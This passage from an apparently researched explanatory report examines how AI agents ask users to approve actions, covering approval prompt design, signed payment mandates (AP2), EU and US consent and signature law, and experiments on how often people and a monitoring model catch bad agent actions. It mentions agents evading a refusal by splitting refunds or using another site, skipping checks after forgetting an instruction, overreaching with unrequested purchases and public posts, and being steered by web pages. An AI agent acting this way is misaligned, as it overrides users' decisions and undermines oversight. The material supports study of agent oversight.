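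Seeing the exact name may remind her that her driving licence says "Danielle". For an email, the prompt should show every recipient's full address, the text and any attachments.

These details should come from the pending call, because a summary written by the model can repeat the model's mistake. Workato sells business agents, and its *User confirmation* documentation describes how models fill in wrong values. If a user mentions two support tickets in one conversation, the agent may update the wrong one. If the user asks for leave "starting Monday", the agent may make up an end date. A summary such as "I'll update your ticket" or "I'll book your leave" would look fine in either case. If the agent picked the wrong Tom from Dana's address book, she could catch the mistake from his email address, but not from "Send the meeting details to Tom".

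Copying the arguments onto the screen isn't always enough. The book_flight tool takes a flight identifier but no fare, so Dana would see a string that means nothing to her and no price. The software has to look up the identifier in the travel company's records and show her the flight and total from there. If it asks the model to explain the identifier instead, Dana is again relying on the model's summary.

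A tool call doesn't include a description of its consequences. The tool's developers can write descriptions in advance, such as "This charges your card now and you can't get a refund", and have the software pick the right one for the fare. Engineers may be able to read a command that deletes files, but most people need to be told which files will be deleted and whether they can get them back. A sample card in MUI's *Tool approval*, a manual for a library of interface components, reads only "Are you sure you want to delete all files?" If a product copied this wording, its users would have to guess which files it meant.

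### What the person can answer

If Dana chooses "Allow once", the call runs once with the values on her screen. The agent should then tell her the result. Buying a second ticket requires a new approval, even if every argument is the same.

"Always allow" also creates a standing rule, which is a decision made in advance about a class of actions. The prompt has to make clear which actions the rule covers. If Dana chooses it for an email to Tom, it could cover later emails to Tom, all emails, or everything the agent can do in her mail account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* also describes a narrower choice, which approves the current action and future low-risk ones through the same account. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of organisation-managed workspaces, or for actions that need additional safety review. The agent can stop asking about actions a standing rule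 covers, but it should still report them.

Some prompts let the person edit the values. In Van Johnson's example, a reviewer reduces a refund to $25 instead of rejecting it. Dana could change her first name from "Dana" to "Danielle". The software should run the corrected call and tell the model what changed. Otherwise, the agent may put the old name on the car-hire agreement. If she changes the date instead, the $450 fare no longer applies, so the software has to find the new fare and show her the prompt again.

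A refusal is most useful when it includes a reason. If Dana writes "too expensive", the agent can look for a cheaper flight, but if she writes only "No", it can't tell whether she objects to the price, the time or the whole trip. The agent must not get around the refusal by making the same purchase through another website. If a reviewer rejects a $200 refund because it exceeds the limit, issuing two $100 refunds would also evade the decision. MUI's components give a refused call its own final state, "output-denied", which helps an application distinguish refusals from technical failures that the agent may reasonably retry.

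The person can also take over and do the step herself. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, describe two web-browsing agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, that let users take control of the agent's computer, for example to sign in to a website, and then hand it back. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* recommends taking over to enter passwords instead of typing them in chat. When the agent resumes, it should read the page again before acting, because Dana may have chosen another flight or already paid.

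### When a value changes after approval

Suppose Dana approves the flight at $450, and the fare rises to $520 before the booking goes through. Her approval should lapse, because it covered only the $450 fare. The agent should show her a new prompt with both fares.

To detect the change, the software has to save what Dana approved and compare it with what it is about to do. In Van Johnson's toolkit, an approval applies to one call's identifier, so a new call needs a new approval. But book_flight has no argument for the fare, so the same call could cost $450 at 9:00 and $520 at 10:00. The comparison has to include the looked-up values Dana saw as well as the arguments. It should ignore details that change on every attempt, such as a request number, because they would trigger pointless prompts.

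The fare can still rise between the software's check and the booking, so it is safer to send the approved total with the booking and have the travel company's server reject any higher charge. The approval should also expire, and it should work only once so that a repeated message can't buy a second ticket. DevToCash's design sends the approval as a signed token that nobody can forge or reuse.

Dana could avoid some of these interruptions by approving a limit. If she agrees to pay up to $480, the agent can buy the ticket at $470 but has to ask again at $520. But her limit covers only the price. If the $450 fare had allowed changes and the airline now sells only a ticket that can't be changed at that price, the agent has to ask her about the new terms.

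### One call or the whole plan

When Dana approves each call separately, every prompt can show real values because the call already exists. But she may have to respond many times, and she sees only one piece of the trip at a time. She could buy a nonrefundable flight before learning that no hire cars are available. Kiro's users faced similar interruptions. For the tool to fix one failing test, they used to have to approve the test run, the file edit and the rerun separately.

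Approving a plan requires one decision, and Dana can see the whole trip first. The difficulty is that most of the calls don't exist yet, and some depend on the results of others. If she simply approves "book the trip", the model decides what that includes, and she has little more protection than Yue's instruction gave her. The plan needs limits that software can check against every later call:

| Step | Dana approves in advance | The agent must ask again if |
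|---|---|---|
| Flight | The 8:10 on 12 January, changeable fare, up to $480 | The flight or terms change, or the fare exceeds $480 |
| Car | Compact, Tuesday only, up to $90, free cancellation | The company substitutes a larger car for $110 |
| Invitations | The five named people, 11:00 to 12:00 | The time changes or somebody wants to add a sixth person |

A call within these limits can run without another prompt. The software still intercepts it, but Dana's decision is already in the rule. If she has set a budget for the whole trip, the software also has to keep a running total, because purchases that are each within their own limit could together exceed the budget.

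Plan approval suits steps that Dana can describe in advance and undo afterwards. For expensive or irreversible steps, a product can combine the two methods by letting the agent search and place holds under the plan, then asking her to approve the final purchase. Signing the car-hire agreement should always need its own approval, because she can't accept terms she hasn't seen.

### How Dots and Muse ask

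Dots make purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service. According to the 13 November entry in OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the Ukrainian edition of its release notes, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and selected card, then authorises the purchase with Face ID, Touch ID or a similar check. Wallet hides the real card number from both the agent and the shop. OpenAI first offered Wallet to US subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan, then extended it to US Plus subscribers on 2 December (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

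OpenAI warns that approving a purchase doesn't confirm the order, and tells users to check for the merchant's confirmation. Dana's approval lets the agent try to buy the ticket, but the airline could have sold the last seat by then.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a Dot acts. In apps connected to ChatGPT, users can choose to approve every action, only changes, or only higher-risk actions. Sending an email or message may need additional review, and OpenAI sometimes blocks an action without asking the user to approve it. When ChatGPT uses the Apple Messages plugin on a Mac, the user by default approves both the message and its recipients before ChatGPT sends anything, according to OpenAI's release notes for business customers, *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis* (2026).

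Meta's Muse also asks before sending an email or making a purchase, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). A separate agent called Sentinel intercepts Muse's actions, and none of them reach the internet unless Sentinel approves. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but the system keeps the two apart. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can also limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, and can let Muse read their email without letting it send any.

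Muse therefore can't skip the check by forgetting an instruction, as Yue's agent did. Sentinel could still misjudge an action and let it through without asking. Muse keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do. Dana could use the record of plans to stop an action before it happens, but the record of past actions would only help her find and repair a mistake.

OpenAI is more specific than Meta about what the user sees before a purchase. Meta promises in its announcement to check with the user but doesn't list what the prompt contains. OpenAI's list for Wallet omits whether the buyer can cancel or get a refund, which Dana would want to know before buying a nonrefundable ticket. Neither company's description covers what happens if the price changes between approval and checkout.

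## How payments and signatures tie consent to exact terms

If Dana disputes the $450 charge for her flight in March, the travel company and her bank will want evidence of who agreed to which terms, and whether anything changed afterwards. A typed "yes" is weak evidence. The chat log adds little, because the agent's provider controls the server it sits on and the travel company can't tell whether someone has altered it. A better record would tie Dana's agreement to the exact terms, in a form the travel company can check without trusting the agent.

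### Signing the $450 flight

One method uses a digest and a passkey. A digest is a short code computed from a text of any length. SHA-256, a common way of computing one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same digest, but changing $450 to $451 gives a completely different one, and finding two texts that share a digest should be practically impossible.

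A passkey is a pair of keys that Dana's phone creates for one online service. The private key stays on her phone or in her password manager, and the service receives the public key. Her phone signs with the private key only after she unlocks it with her fingerprint, face or PIN. The service can use the public key to check a signature but not to make one.

The purchase could then go like this:

1. The travel company writes out the terms: the passenger's name, the 8:10 on 12 January, the company's own name as payee, a total of $450 and no refund. It adds an expiry time and a number that it will never use again.
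2. Dana's device shows her these terms, taken straight from the company's text. The model doesn't rewrite them.
3. The device computes the digest of that text.
4. Dana unlocks her passkey, and her phone signs the digest.
5. The company computes the digest of its own copy and uses Dana's public key to check that her signature matches it. It also checks the expiry time and the number.
6. If everything matches, the company sells her the ticket and stores the terms with the signature.

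The check in the fifth step stops several things that a chat "yes" would let through:

| What happens after Dana signs | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| The fare rises to $520 | The new terms have a different digest, so the company has to ask her again |
| Someone edits the refund rule | Her signature no longer matches the terms |
| The agent sends the signed order twice | The digest matches, but the company has already used that number |
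| The agent sends the order after the deadline | The digest matches, but the offer has expired |

Both sides have to write the terms identically, because even an extra space or a different field order changes the digest. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) checkout standard, therefore prescribes a single way of writing the data.

The weak point is the screen in the second step. A passkey prompt usually shows the website and the account, but not the fare. A tampered page could show Dana $450 while giving her phone the digest of a $4,500 order, and she can't check a 64-character digest by eye. Secure Payment Confirmation, a W3C specification, reduces this risk for payments. The browser, which the shop doesn't control, displays the payee and the amount, and the passkey signs both. Dana still has to trust the page to show other terms correctly, such as the refund rule.

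The signature identifies a key, and it identifies Dana only if the company linked that key to the right customer when she registered it. Even then, a relative who knows her PIN could have signed. The signature also can't show that she read the terms before touching the sensor.

### Mandates for a buyer who is present or away

Dana's signature protects the travel company more than it protects her. If the company later claims the ticket didn't include a checked bag, she needs a copy of the terms the company signed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) requires both sides to sign. Google launched it with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

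AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what a person has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The launch version had three kinds, for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. The checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy what is in the basket. The payment mandate shows payment companies that the agent may pay for it. One of these companies is the credential provider, which holds Dana's payment details and decides whether the agent may use them.

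If Dana is there to approve the flight, the purchase takes the following course, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent assembles the booking. The travel company returns a checkout, a statement of what it is selling and at what price, with its own signature.
2. The agent chooses one of Dana's cards and drafts both mandates, each tied to the digest of the signed checkout.
3. A "trusted surface" shows her the mandates, checks her fingerprint or other proof of identity, and signs them. This is a screen that ordinary code controls, with no language model involved.
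4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and gives the agent a token that allows the payment.
5. The travel company compares the checkout mandate with its current version of the booking, then starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
6. Signed receipts go back to the agent.

The digest ties the two mandates together, so nobody can use Dana's permission to pay for the flight on a different purchase. But a digest alone can reveal a predictable purchase, because someone could compute the digests of thousands of likely checkouts and look for a match with hers. AP2 prevents this by requiring the seller to use a kind of signature with a random part, so identical purchases give different digests.

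In AP2's other mode, Dana sets limits in advance and doesn't have to be present for the purchase. She approves "open" mandates that contain her constraints, such as a flight on 12 January for up to $480. They also contain the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a suitable ticket, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and sends them with the open ones. The travel company then checks the purchase against Dana's constraints.

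| | Dana is present | Dana has set limits |
|---|---|---|
| What she approves | One exact purchase | Constraints on a later purchase |
| Who signs the open mandates | Nobody, because there are none | The trusted surface, after she approves |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The trusted surface, after she approves | The agent, with its own key |
| What the seller checks | That she approved this checkout | That the checkout fits her constraints |

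If the seller can't settle whether a constraint holds, it can return an error that brings Dana back to approve the exact purchase.

AP2 also allows a "trusted agent provider" model, in which the company behind the agent obtains Dana's approval and then signs with its own key rather than hers. The seller then has the provider's word that Dana agreed, so the evidence is only as reliable as the provider's approval screen and records. In a dispute between Dana and the provider, that signature would do very little to prove what she agreed to.

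AP2 assumes that "the Agent itself is a potential attacker", so sellers and payment companies must check mandates with ordinary code. But one safeguard still relies on the agent following a rule that it must not use an open mandate for a second purchase unless it has received a rejection for the first. A faulty agent could break this rule and buy two tickets, each within the $480 limit. A safer design would have the credential provider keep its own record of which mandates the agent has used.

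AP2 has many backers but little visible use. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, where two working groups will continue to develop it, according to AP2. Lumar (2026), a company that tests websites, had found no verified third-party deployment by 28 July.

The Universal Commerce Protocol covers the rest of the transaction, such as building the basket and updating the checkout. Its AP2 extension specifies where the two mandates go in the messages. The checkout mandate must contain the seller's complete response, including the seller's signature, so the signature on the mandate covers both. If either party changes the fare afterwards, at least one signature fails verification.

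Card networks started with a different problem, which was identifying the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has an agent sign its requests to a shop's website, so the shop can tell a recognised agent from an unknown bot. This would show the travel company that Dana's agent is genuine, but not that she agreed to $450. The networks' shared technical body, EMVCo, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework is meant to give the companies in a card payment access to what the consumer authorised, which they don't routinely exchange today.

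### What EU law requires of a payment

The EU already requires something close to the signed flight order. When a payer starts an electronic payment, the bank or other payment provider must apply strong customer authentication. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes this as at least two independent proofs from three categories: something the payer knows, something they have and something they are. A passkey can supply two of these proofs, the phone and the fingerprint.

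For remote payments, the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* also requires the provider to tell the payer the amount and the payee, and to use an authentication code specific to both. The provider may accept only a code that matches the original amount and payee. If Dana had a European bank and authenticated a payment of $450 to the travel company, her code couldn't authorise $520 or a payment to anyone else. Lawyers call this dynamic linking. It doesn't protect the other terms, so the same code would work for a $450 ticket whether or not the ticket was refundable.

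The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets providers use digital signatures, among other methods, as authentication codes. Under its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, if the final amount of a payment is unknown at the start, the authentication must be specific to the maximum the payer has agreed to. A limit of $480 for one named travel company would therefore fit the rule fairly well, but permission to buy from whichever airline is cheapest would fit badly because, under the recitals, the payer should also specify the payee.

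Lawyers disagree about how flexible the rule is. Addleshaw Goddard argues that strong authentication is impossible when transactions take place without direct interaction with the customer. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether the provider would be authenticating the consumer's identity or the agent's delegated authority. AP2 authenticates Dana when she signs the limits and relies on the agent's key to prove the rest. Ashurst notes that the current directive, PSD2, leaves the form of consent to an agreement between the payer and the provider. A bank could therefore agree to accept a signed mandate as consent. But authentication is a separate requirement, which a contract between Dana and her bank can't waive.

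These rules remain in force while the EU replaces them. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its position on a new directive and a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none. The European Parliament still had to hold its second reading, so neither was law in early November. In April, Clifford Chance had expected publication by early summer and most of the regulation to apply in the first half of 2028 (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026). According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian wire report, the regulation's measures will apply between 18 and 21 months after publication. Even if it were published in December 2026, the first measures would not apply until June 2028.

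A separate EU rule, Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive (2011), requires sellers to make sure that consumers explicitly acknowledge, when ordering, that they are taking on an obligation to pay. If consumers order by pressing a button, its label must say "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the seller doesn't comply, the consumer isn't bound by the order. This rule applies to flights too, although the directive exempts passenger transport from most of its rules.

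The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the rule strictly in 2022. A man had booked hotel rooms in Germany by pressing a Booking.com button labelled "complete booking", didn't turn up, and received a bill for €2,240. The court held that only the words on the button count, however clear the rest of the page is.

The directive assumes that a person presses the button. If Dana's agent presses it, the label has been shown only to the model, so one could argue either that she acknowledged the cost through her agent or that she never acknowledged it. An agent product can avoid the question by putting the required wording, such as "Pay $450", on its own approval button. But the duty still falls on the seller, who may have no control over what the agent shows its user.

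### What makes a mark a signature

In cryptography, a signature is the result of a calculation with a private key, but in law it depends on whether someone meant to sign. The federal ESIGN Act of 2000, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2004), defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that is attached to or logically associated with a record and "executed or adopted by a ...".

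Dana's typed "yes" to the car-hire agreement could meet this definition without cryptography if it clearly belonged to the agreement and she meant to sign. Conversely, a server that automatically signs every message produces a valid cryptographic signature each time, although nobody intends to agree to anything. Cryptography helps the hire company prove later who signed and what the text was.

ESIGN prevents a court from rejecting a contract or signature solely because it is electronic. It does not change the other requirements for a valid contract, and it excludes some documents, such as wills and notices that a household's water or power will be cut off.

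The companion state law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It therefore applies both in Boston, where Dana lives, and in Chicago, where she collects the car.

UETA attributes a signature to a person if it was "the act of the person", and lets the other side show this in any manner, including with evidence that a security procedure works. The hire company could therefore point to Dana's passkey, though she could still produce evidence of forgery. Proving who signed can be hard in practice. The law firm Troutman (2021), in an otherwise favourable review of the two acts, lists tying an electronic signature to a specific person among the remaining problems.

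The hire company also has to let Dana keep a copy of the agreement. Under UETA, a company that prevents the recipient from storing or printing an electronic record can't enforce that record against them. If the agreement appeared only once in the agent's browser, with saving disabled, the company would have trouble using it to claim for damage.

### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

Both acts already cover a simpler kind of agent. They define an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a record without a person reviewing it. Under UETA, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. The intention to contract comes from people's decision to program and use them.

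The official comments on UETA treat such a program as its user's tool, which "has no independent volition of its own". In their example, a computer orders goods when stocks run low and puts its owner's name on the order, and both the order and the signature count as the owner's. By the same reasoning, if Dana sets her agent to work and it books the 6:05 by mistake, she would usually be responsible for the booking.

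ESIGN protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which depends on other law. A travel company would point out that Dana had connected her account and given the agent the task. She might reply that she had told it to search and never to buy.

UETA lets individuals avoid the effect of some mistakes. Suppose Dana is using the travel company's automated site herself and enters two tickets instead of one. She can avoid the effect of the error if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. Once she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the company and take reasonable steps to return what she received, and she must not have benefited from what she received. The company can't remove this right in its terms and conditions, but it can prevent the problem by adding a confirmation screen. One purpose of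 the rule is to encourage companies to do so.

This right covers errors that an individual makes when dealing with another party's electronic agent. If Dana correctly asks for one ticket and her own agent orders two, the right doesn't apply because she didn't make the error. Under the comments, the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern such system errors. If Dana says "13 January" when she means the 12th, the error is hers, but she made it while talking to her own agent. The text was written for people dealing with a seller's machine and doesn't clearly cover that case.

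Another UETA rule, which covers errors by machines as well as people, could help her. Suppose she and the travel company have agreed to a security procedure that detects changes or errors in their messages, such as comparing digests, and her signed order for one ticket reaches the company as an order for two. If her side followed the procedure and the company skipped a check that would have caught the change, she can avoid the effect of the altered order. Comparing digests wouldn't help if her agent had written "two" from the start, because the company would have received exactly what the agent sent.

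### May the agent sign for Dana?

American law gives considerable support to the view that an agent may accept terms on a person's behalf. UETA lets programs form contracts that nobody has reviewed, and in its example of a computer that orders stock, the computer even signs with its owner's name. If Dana has never seen the car-hire terms, she hasn't accepted them in any ordinary sense, but a court might still hold her to them because her agent clicked "I agree". Businesses have long bought supplies this way, and the system would be of little use if each order needed a human signature.

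But Proskauer still calls it a "foundational legal question" whether deals that an AI tool makes for its user are enforceable. UETA's comments assume a program that stays within preset instructions. They add that if software comes to learn and act autonomously, courts may interpret the definition to take account of it, but they don't say how. A human assistant could sign with Dana's authority under the law of agency, but the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading American summary of that law, says a computer program can't be an agent in this legal sense. The hire company would have to argue instead that the program was Dana's tool, and that argument is strongest when the program does what Dana set it to do.

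The rules on consumer disclosures give Dana another reason to handle the document herself. Where a law requires a company to give a consumer information in writing, ESIGN allows an electronic version only if the consumer has agreed to it electronically, in a way that reasonably shows they can open the information in that form. If the agent clicks through this step, the click shows only that the agent can open the file. That is a risk, although under ESIGN the lack of this demonstration doesn't by itself make the contract unenforceable.

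European law puts more weight on the signer's control. The eIDAS Regulation (2014) recognises three levels of electronic signature:

| Level | What it needs | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature | Electronic data that a person uses to sign, such as a typed name | A court can't reject it solely because it is electronic |
| Advanced | A unique link to the signer, a way to identify them, a signing key under their sole control, and a way to detect later changes to the text | The same rule, but it makes stronger evidence |
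| Qualified | An advanced signature from a certified device, backed by a qualified certificate of identity | The same effect as a handwritten signature |

Under eIDAS, the signatory is always a natural person. For an advanced signature, the signer must be able to use the key, "with a high level of confidence", under their sole control. A passkey that only Dana's fingerprint can unlock could meet this requirement, though an ordinary passkey does not include a certificate of her identity. If she unlocks the key in advance and the agent can then sign with it at any time, it is hard to say she has sole control. The signature might still count at the lowest level, but the hire company would have to prove by other means that she agreed.

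The agent should therefore bring Dana the car-hire agreement and let her sign it. The agent can find the document, fill in her details and point out the $500 excess, then pass the final text to a screen that computes the digest and asks for her passkey. This takes her perhaps a minute and removes most of the arguments about attribution, control and which text applied. The case for letting the agent sign is stronger when the same parties repeat a small transaction under terms that a person has already accepted, as with the stock orders.

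### What a spending limit leaves open

Limits set in advance put the agent in this uncertain area even when every signature is valid. Suppose Dana signs an open mandate for a morning flight from Boston to Chicago on 12 January, for up to $480. The 6:05 and the 8:10 both qualify, and each has two fares below the limit, one of which allows no changes, so four tickets satisfy her mandate. The agent buys the 6:05 at the fare that allows no changes, for $470, although the 8:10 costs $450.

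The travel company checks the constraints and finds nothing wrong. The mandates prove that someone approved those limits with the right key, that the agent stayed within them, and that the company charged the price it had signed. They don't prove that Dana wanted the 6:05, or that the agent compared the flights, understood her request, or ignored a web page designed to steer it towards the more expensive ticket. If she had added "the 8:10" and "changeable" to the constraints, only one ticket would have qualified, and the signatures would prove much more.

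It is unclear who should bear the loss when an agent makes a purchase its user regrets. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month. Under existing UK rules, the payment provider generally bears the loss from unauthorised transactions, but this user hasn't specifically authorised any of the agent's purchases. Read literally, the rule could make the provider responsible for every purchase the user regrets, whereas if the budget counts as authorising everything within it, the user bears the loss from every bad choice. The firm suggests that regulators might split authorisation into stages, starting with whether the user authorised the agent to act at all, and in what respect.

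Current law supports arguments on both sides. In the EU, under PSD2, a provider's record of a payment doesn't necessarily prove that the payer authorised it, which would help Dana. In the US, Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, could help the bank. If a consumer gives someone else her card, that person's payments don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The rule refers to a person, so it is uncertain whether it covers software, but a bank could argue that Dana took the same risk when she connected her card to an agent.

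The UK government's July 2026 consultation on payment services covers authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised transactions, according to the law firm Ashfords in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026). Ashfords describes the difficult case as one where an authorised agent "produces an unauthorised outcome", and its examples include an agent that books the cheapest journey to meet a set of preferences.

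Better records would narrow the dispute. The agent could save the flights it found, their prices and its reason for choosing one, and the travel company could sign the list of offers it sent. These records would show that the 8:10 flight was available for $450. Whether the agent should have chosen that flight would still depend on what Dana originally asked for, and AP2 does not cover how the agent turns her request into a mandate.

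## How well people judge what they are asked to approve

An approval prompt protects Dana only if she refuses the actions she doesn't want. If she always presses "Allow", the prompt only delays the agent and records her consent. In experiments published in 2026, people refused anywhere from about one in seven bad actions to three in four.

### One dangerous command in a session

In the largest experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did programming work with the company's coding agent in an environment set up for the study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary approval prompt, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation was about their answers to prompts.

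Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. In auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user about each. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The number that both caught is therefore 143 − 6, or equally 937 − 800, which is 137. The other cells follow:

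| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Between them, the testers and auto mode caught 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode caught alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116.

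The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts after answering many of them. But Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to present the dangerous command, so the decline may partly reflect differences between testers, since those who click through prompts quickly may also reach the fiftieth sooner.

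The company was evaluating its own product in a post explaining why it had made auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk.

Anthropic adds that Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. It sees this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which may well be true, but the gap alone doesn't prove it. If 97 of every 100 prompts are for harmless actions, a careful reviewer would refuse only three. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want a different design. Comparing how well people review actions and plans would require knowing how many of each were bad, and how many of the bad ones users refused.

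### A day with seven unrequested actions

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with 113 US residents who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting email to getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride, were necessary for the task. The other seven were overreach: actions beyond what the person had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance, reading bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

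One group decided on each action separately. For a second group, a model had compared each action with the task in advance and let eight run without asking. Before the day began, the third group chose a standing rule ("do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Case by case | Model screens first | Standing rules |
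|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the action and the order of the day, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than model screening, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Among the originally assigned participants, the gap between standing rules and case-by-case approval was larger, at 25.0 points.

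Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", so most rules did not decide in advance whether an action could run. The "ask" rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 of the 245 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

People with rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the case-by-case group. Some of this gap may exist because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so didn't see those prompts. But the blocking rates in the table cover every action, including those that "never" rules stopped, so this can't explain why standing rules blocked less overall. Perhaps people relaxed because they thought the rules were protecting them. The experiment can't test that, though participants reported feeling highly in control under all three arrangements.

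People also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how they wanted an agent to handle various actions. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group had answered "never" and later saw a prompt for that action. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. A person may decide that the $12 insurance the agent offers is a good idea. In the case-by-case group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm their flight, a step many people would find helpful. Excluding that action raises the group's blocking rate from 60% to 68%. Yan measured whether people hold an agent to their original request, whereas the coding experiment measured whether they stop a clearly dangerous command.

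### Why people did better in one experiment than the other

Case-by-case approvers blocked more than four times as large a share of bad actions as the coding testers did. Of the required actions, 94% still went ahead, so the approvers weren't simply refusing everything. The experiments also differed in how often bad actions appeared, how many prompts people saw, what the prompts said and what else people had to do.

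Bad actions were far more common in the simulated day, at seven out of 18, than in the coding session, which had only one. A person who has refused one strange request has reason to watch for another. But when screening in Yan's experiment raised the share of prompts that were overreach from 39% to 70%, people blocked no more of it. That counts against frequency as the main explanation, although both shares are far higher than one in fifty.

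*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a small laboratory study, suggests that people's suspicion fades quickly after an agent visibly fails. In the study, 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which the automatic checks didn't reveal, and in two others it visibly failed the checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task between the visible failure and the silent defect. Just six people contributed to that last figure. If the pattern holds, people who have just approved a long run of good commands may be less likely to notice a bad one.

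The number of prompts explains only a small part of the gap. Even early in their sessions, the coding testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue from the session can explain the fall from 17% to 5% in the share they rejected, but not the difference between 17% and 60%.

There is better evidence about what the prompt shows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. In one of their scenarios, a user wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from. Four groups of 20 people saw different prompts:

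| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

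Everyone made the same number of decisions and saw the same share of unsafe requests, so the content of the prompt could make a difference of about 31 points. Like the better prompts, Yan's named the data, recipient or amount in ordinary language, while the coding testers saw a command. But people refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the barest prompt in the table, so wording probably doesn't fully explain the 13.6%. Anyone who read the coding testers' command properly would also have seen that it was dangerous.

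The task may matter most, although none of these experiments varied it separately. Yan's participants only had to make decisions, and their instructions compared the job to supervising a new assistant. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were also there to review. The coding testers had work to finish, and every prompt interrupted it. Dana would be in a similar position if her agent sent her dozens of prompts while she prepared a presentation. If she read one prompt about a $450 ticket at a quiet moment, her situation would be more like that of the participants in the simulated day.

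### Damage and habits outside the laboratory

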